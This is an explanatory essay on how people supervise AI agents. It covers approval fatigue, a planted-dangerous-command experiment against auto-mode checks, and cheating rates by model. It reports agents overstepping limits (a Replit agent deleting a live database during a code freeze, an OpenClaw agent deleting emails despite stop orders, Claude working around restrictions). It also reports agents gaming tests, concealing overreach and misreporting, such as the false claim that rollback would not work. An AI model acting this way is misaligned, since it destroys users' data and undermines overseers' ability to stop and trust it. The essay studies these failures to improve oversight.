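The agent paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also paused more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for pausing was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). Another 11% of pauses were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Most pauses were not safety checks. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

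### Better supervision or less of it?

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are focusing their attention on the problems that need it.

But users often interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 19%, they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. In a further 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

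More interruptions may also fail to replace the checks that users gave up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts. If a turn included five prompts and rejections were independent, about 14% of turns would contain a rejection (1 − 0.97^5), which is more than experienced users' 9% interruption rate. Rejections probably cluster, which would lower the 14%, but people could still step in less often overall even if interruptions rose by four percentage points.

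The experienced users are also an unusual group. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who left after a bad experience are missing from this group. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

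Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company presents both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as encouraging. Either could be good news, so the number of interruptions cannot show whether people stop agents in time. Researchers would need to know how many harmful actions occurred and what share of them users stopped.

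The data also come from one company, and mostly from programming. Programmers can test code and review it before release. Anthropic expects supervision to develop more slowly, or differently, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A shopkeeper who uses an agent because they don't know the permit rules is in that position.

### What a 97% approval rate proves

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same August 2026 article. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

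A high approval rate does not by itself prove fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The invented example below compares two users who each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands.

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless commands rejected | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
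| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

To tell them apart, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count how many each user rejects. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline similar to that in the experiment with phone-app warnings.

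The company also ran the same commands past "auto mode", software that checks each action and blocks the ones it classes as risky. The published totals imply these results:

| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The software alone blocked 89% of the commands. Adding a tester would have raised that to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed. Asking these testers to approve every step would therefore have added many interruptions and very little safety.

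The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they were not working on their own projects. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the software would have blocked in this test, which matters because software that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. Even so, 13.6% is so low that careful users could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

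Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Willison agrees that automatic checks are better than constant approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

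Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands, perhaps because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while they are still thinking about the goal. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of single commands. But neither rate measures how often users notice a dangerous step, and they may reject a plan because they prefer another design. A plan can also omit the command that later does the harm. To measure how often users catch a dangerous step, Anthropic could repeat its experiment with one hidden in a plan.

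Another approach is to ask the user less often. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, also has software review its agent's actions. This mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. People may read prompts more carefully when they are rare, though Cursor's figure does not test this.

### Work that looks finished

Users who let an agent finish can still review the result, but the agent's mistakes may not be visible in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, failed visibly or contained a silent defect. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked, and asked how they judged the work. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

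An agent can also influence a decision without making an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each option was equally likely to be favoured, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it no more than half the time on average. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong. But an employer who relies on their independent judgement would get much less of it than expected.

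### Signs worth giving users

Because people find it hard to spot errors in an agent's result, they need signs they can recognise while it works. Four signs are specific to agents or matter more with them than with other AI systems. The table applies these signs to PermitGuide, a fictional agent.

| Sign | Example | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| An action outside the request | You asked for a list of permits, and it opens an application form | Stop the agent and check what it has changed |
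| Repeated failed attempts | The city's website rejects the form three times | Pause the agent and call the permit office |
| A claim of success without evidence | It reports that it has filed the application but shows no receipt number | Look up the application on the city's website |
| An irreversible step | It is about to pay a fee or submit a form | Check the amount, the recipient and the form before approving |

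Even leading models sometimes act outside the request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company found minimal real-world impact. Users can treat such actions as a sign to step in only if their request was clear. An open application form is suspicious if the user wrote "list the permits I need and do not submit anything", but it could be within the scope of "sort out my permits".

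Repeated failure matters partly because the agent may turn to a riskier method. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. Good runs include failures too, because agents often fix code by trying something, failing and correcting it. The number of failures that should trigger a pause therefore has to suit the task. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

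Pausing an agent to redirect it is usually better than abandoning the session. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people the classifier rated as novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Some of these novices may have stopped at the right time, but others probably didn't know enough to redirect an agent that could have finished the task.

Asking an agent whether it did the work properly is a weak check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task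 and took steps to conceal this. The catalogue includes only bad cases, so it can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to look for evidence outside the agent's own report.

The most practical time to involve the user is before an irreversible step. The provider can list these steps in advance and have ordinary software hold each one until the user approves it. If only payments and submissions required approval, a shopkeeper might see two prompts per application instead of 50.

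### How much watching a model needs

The need for supervision varies greatly between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports the highest figure in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

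| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, someone asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

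If these rates held in daily work, a person who gave each agent 50 tasks would expect Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat on about 31 of them and GPT-6.2 Astra probably on none. Actual rates are likely to differ, because a test of cheating needs tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. The ranking also doesn't measure honest mistakes, such as misunderstanding which files the user wanted to keep.

Cheating rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so users need to know which model their agent runs on, not just who developed it, and when the provider changes it. Rare cheating is also hard to catch. At a rate of 0.8%, it would appear about once in 125 runs, and few people would still be reading every action by then. With such a model, limits on what the agent can do are likely to protect users better than advice to watch it closely.

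### Two agents that went too far

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a programming agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems.

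When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved rollback, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters most because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching.

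The user in the second case understood the risks unusually well. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a session to make room. According to her account, which Willison reproduces, the agent lost her instruction in the process.

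The screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, ordered it to stop at 6:02, and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to clear out old emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying she "killed all the processes". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the event more cautiously, as an attempt to delete emails.

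| | Replit | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | No reported warning before the deletion | Visible commands that went beyond the request |
| User | Believed the agent's claim that rollback would not work | Noticed and objected within minutes |
| Control | The freeze did not block the deletion, but recovery was possible | Messages did not stop the agent, but ending its processes did |

Yue and Lemkin both relied on instructions to their agents in place of a technical limit. Yue did almost everything users could be advised to do. She acted on a clear warning sign, but the only control within her reach was a chat message, which the agent could receive without stopping. Lemkin had no comparable chance to intervene before the deletion, and afterwards the agent's false answer hid an available remedy.

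The damage an agent does before it stops depends on its speed and on two delays:

damage = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to reach a working control)

Suppose an agent deletes four emails a second, and its user takes one minute to notice and three more to reach the computer. Over those four minutes, the user loses 960 emails. An instant stop button on the user's phone would cut the loss to 240. Training users to notice sooner could save at most 240 emails, because they would still need three minutes to reach the computer. If the agent could only move emails to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, the user could recover all of them.

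PermitGuide's provider could hold each payment for an hour, put a stop button on the phone as well as the computer, and make the button cut off the agent's access to the bank account instead of sending the agent a message. Shopkeepers could try the button during a practice application, before the agent has any money to spend.
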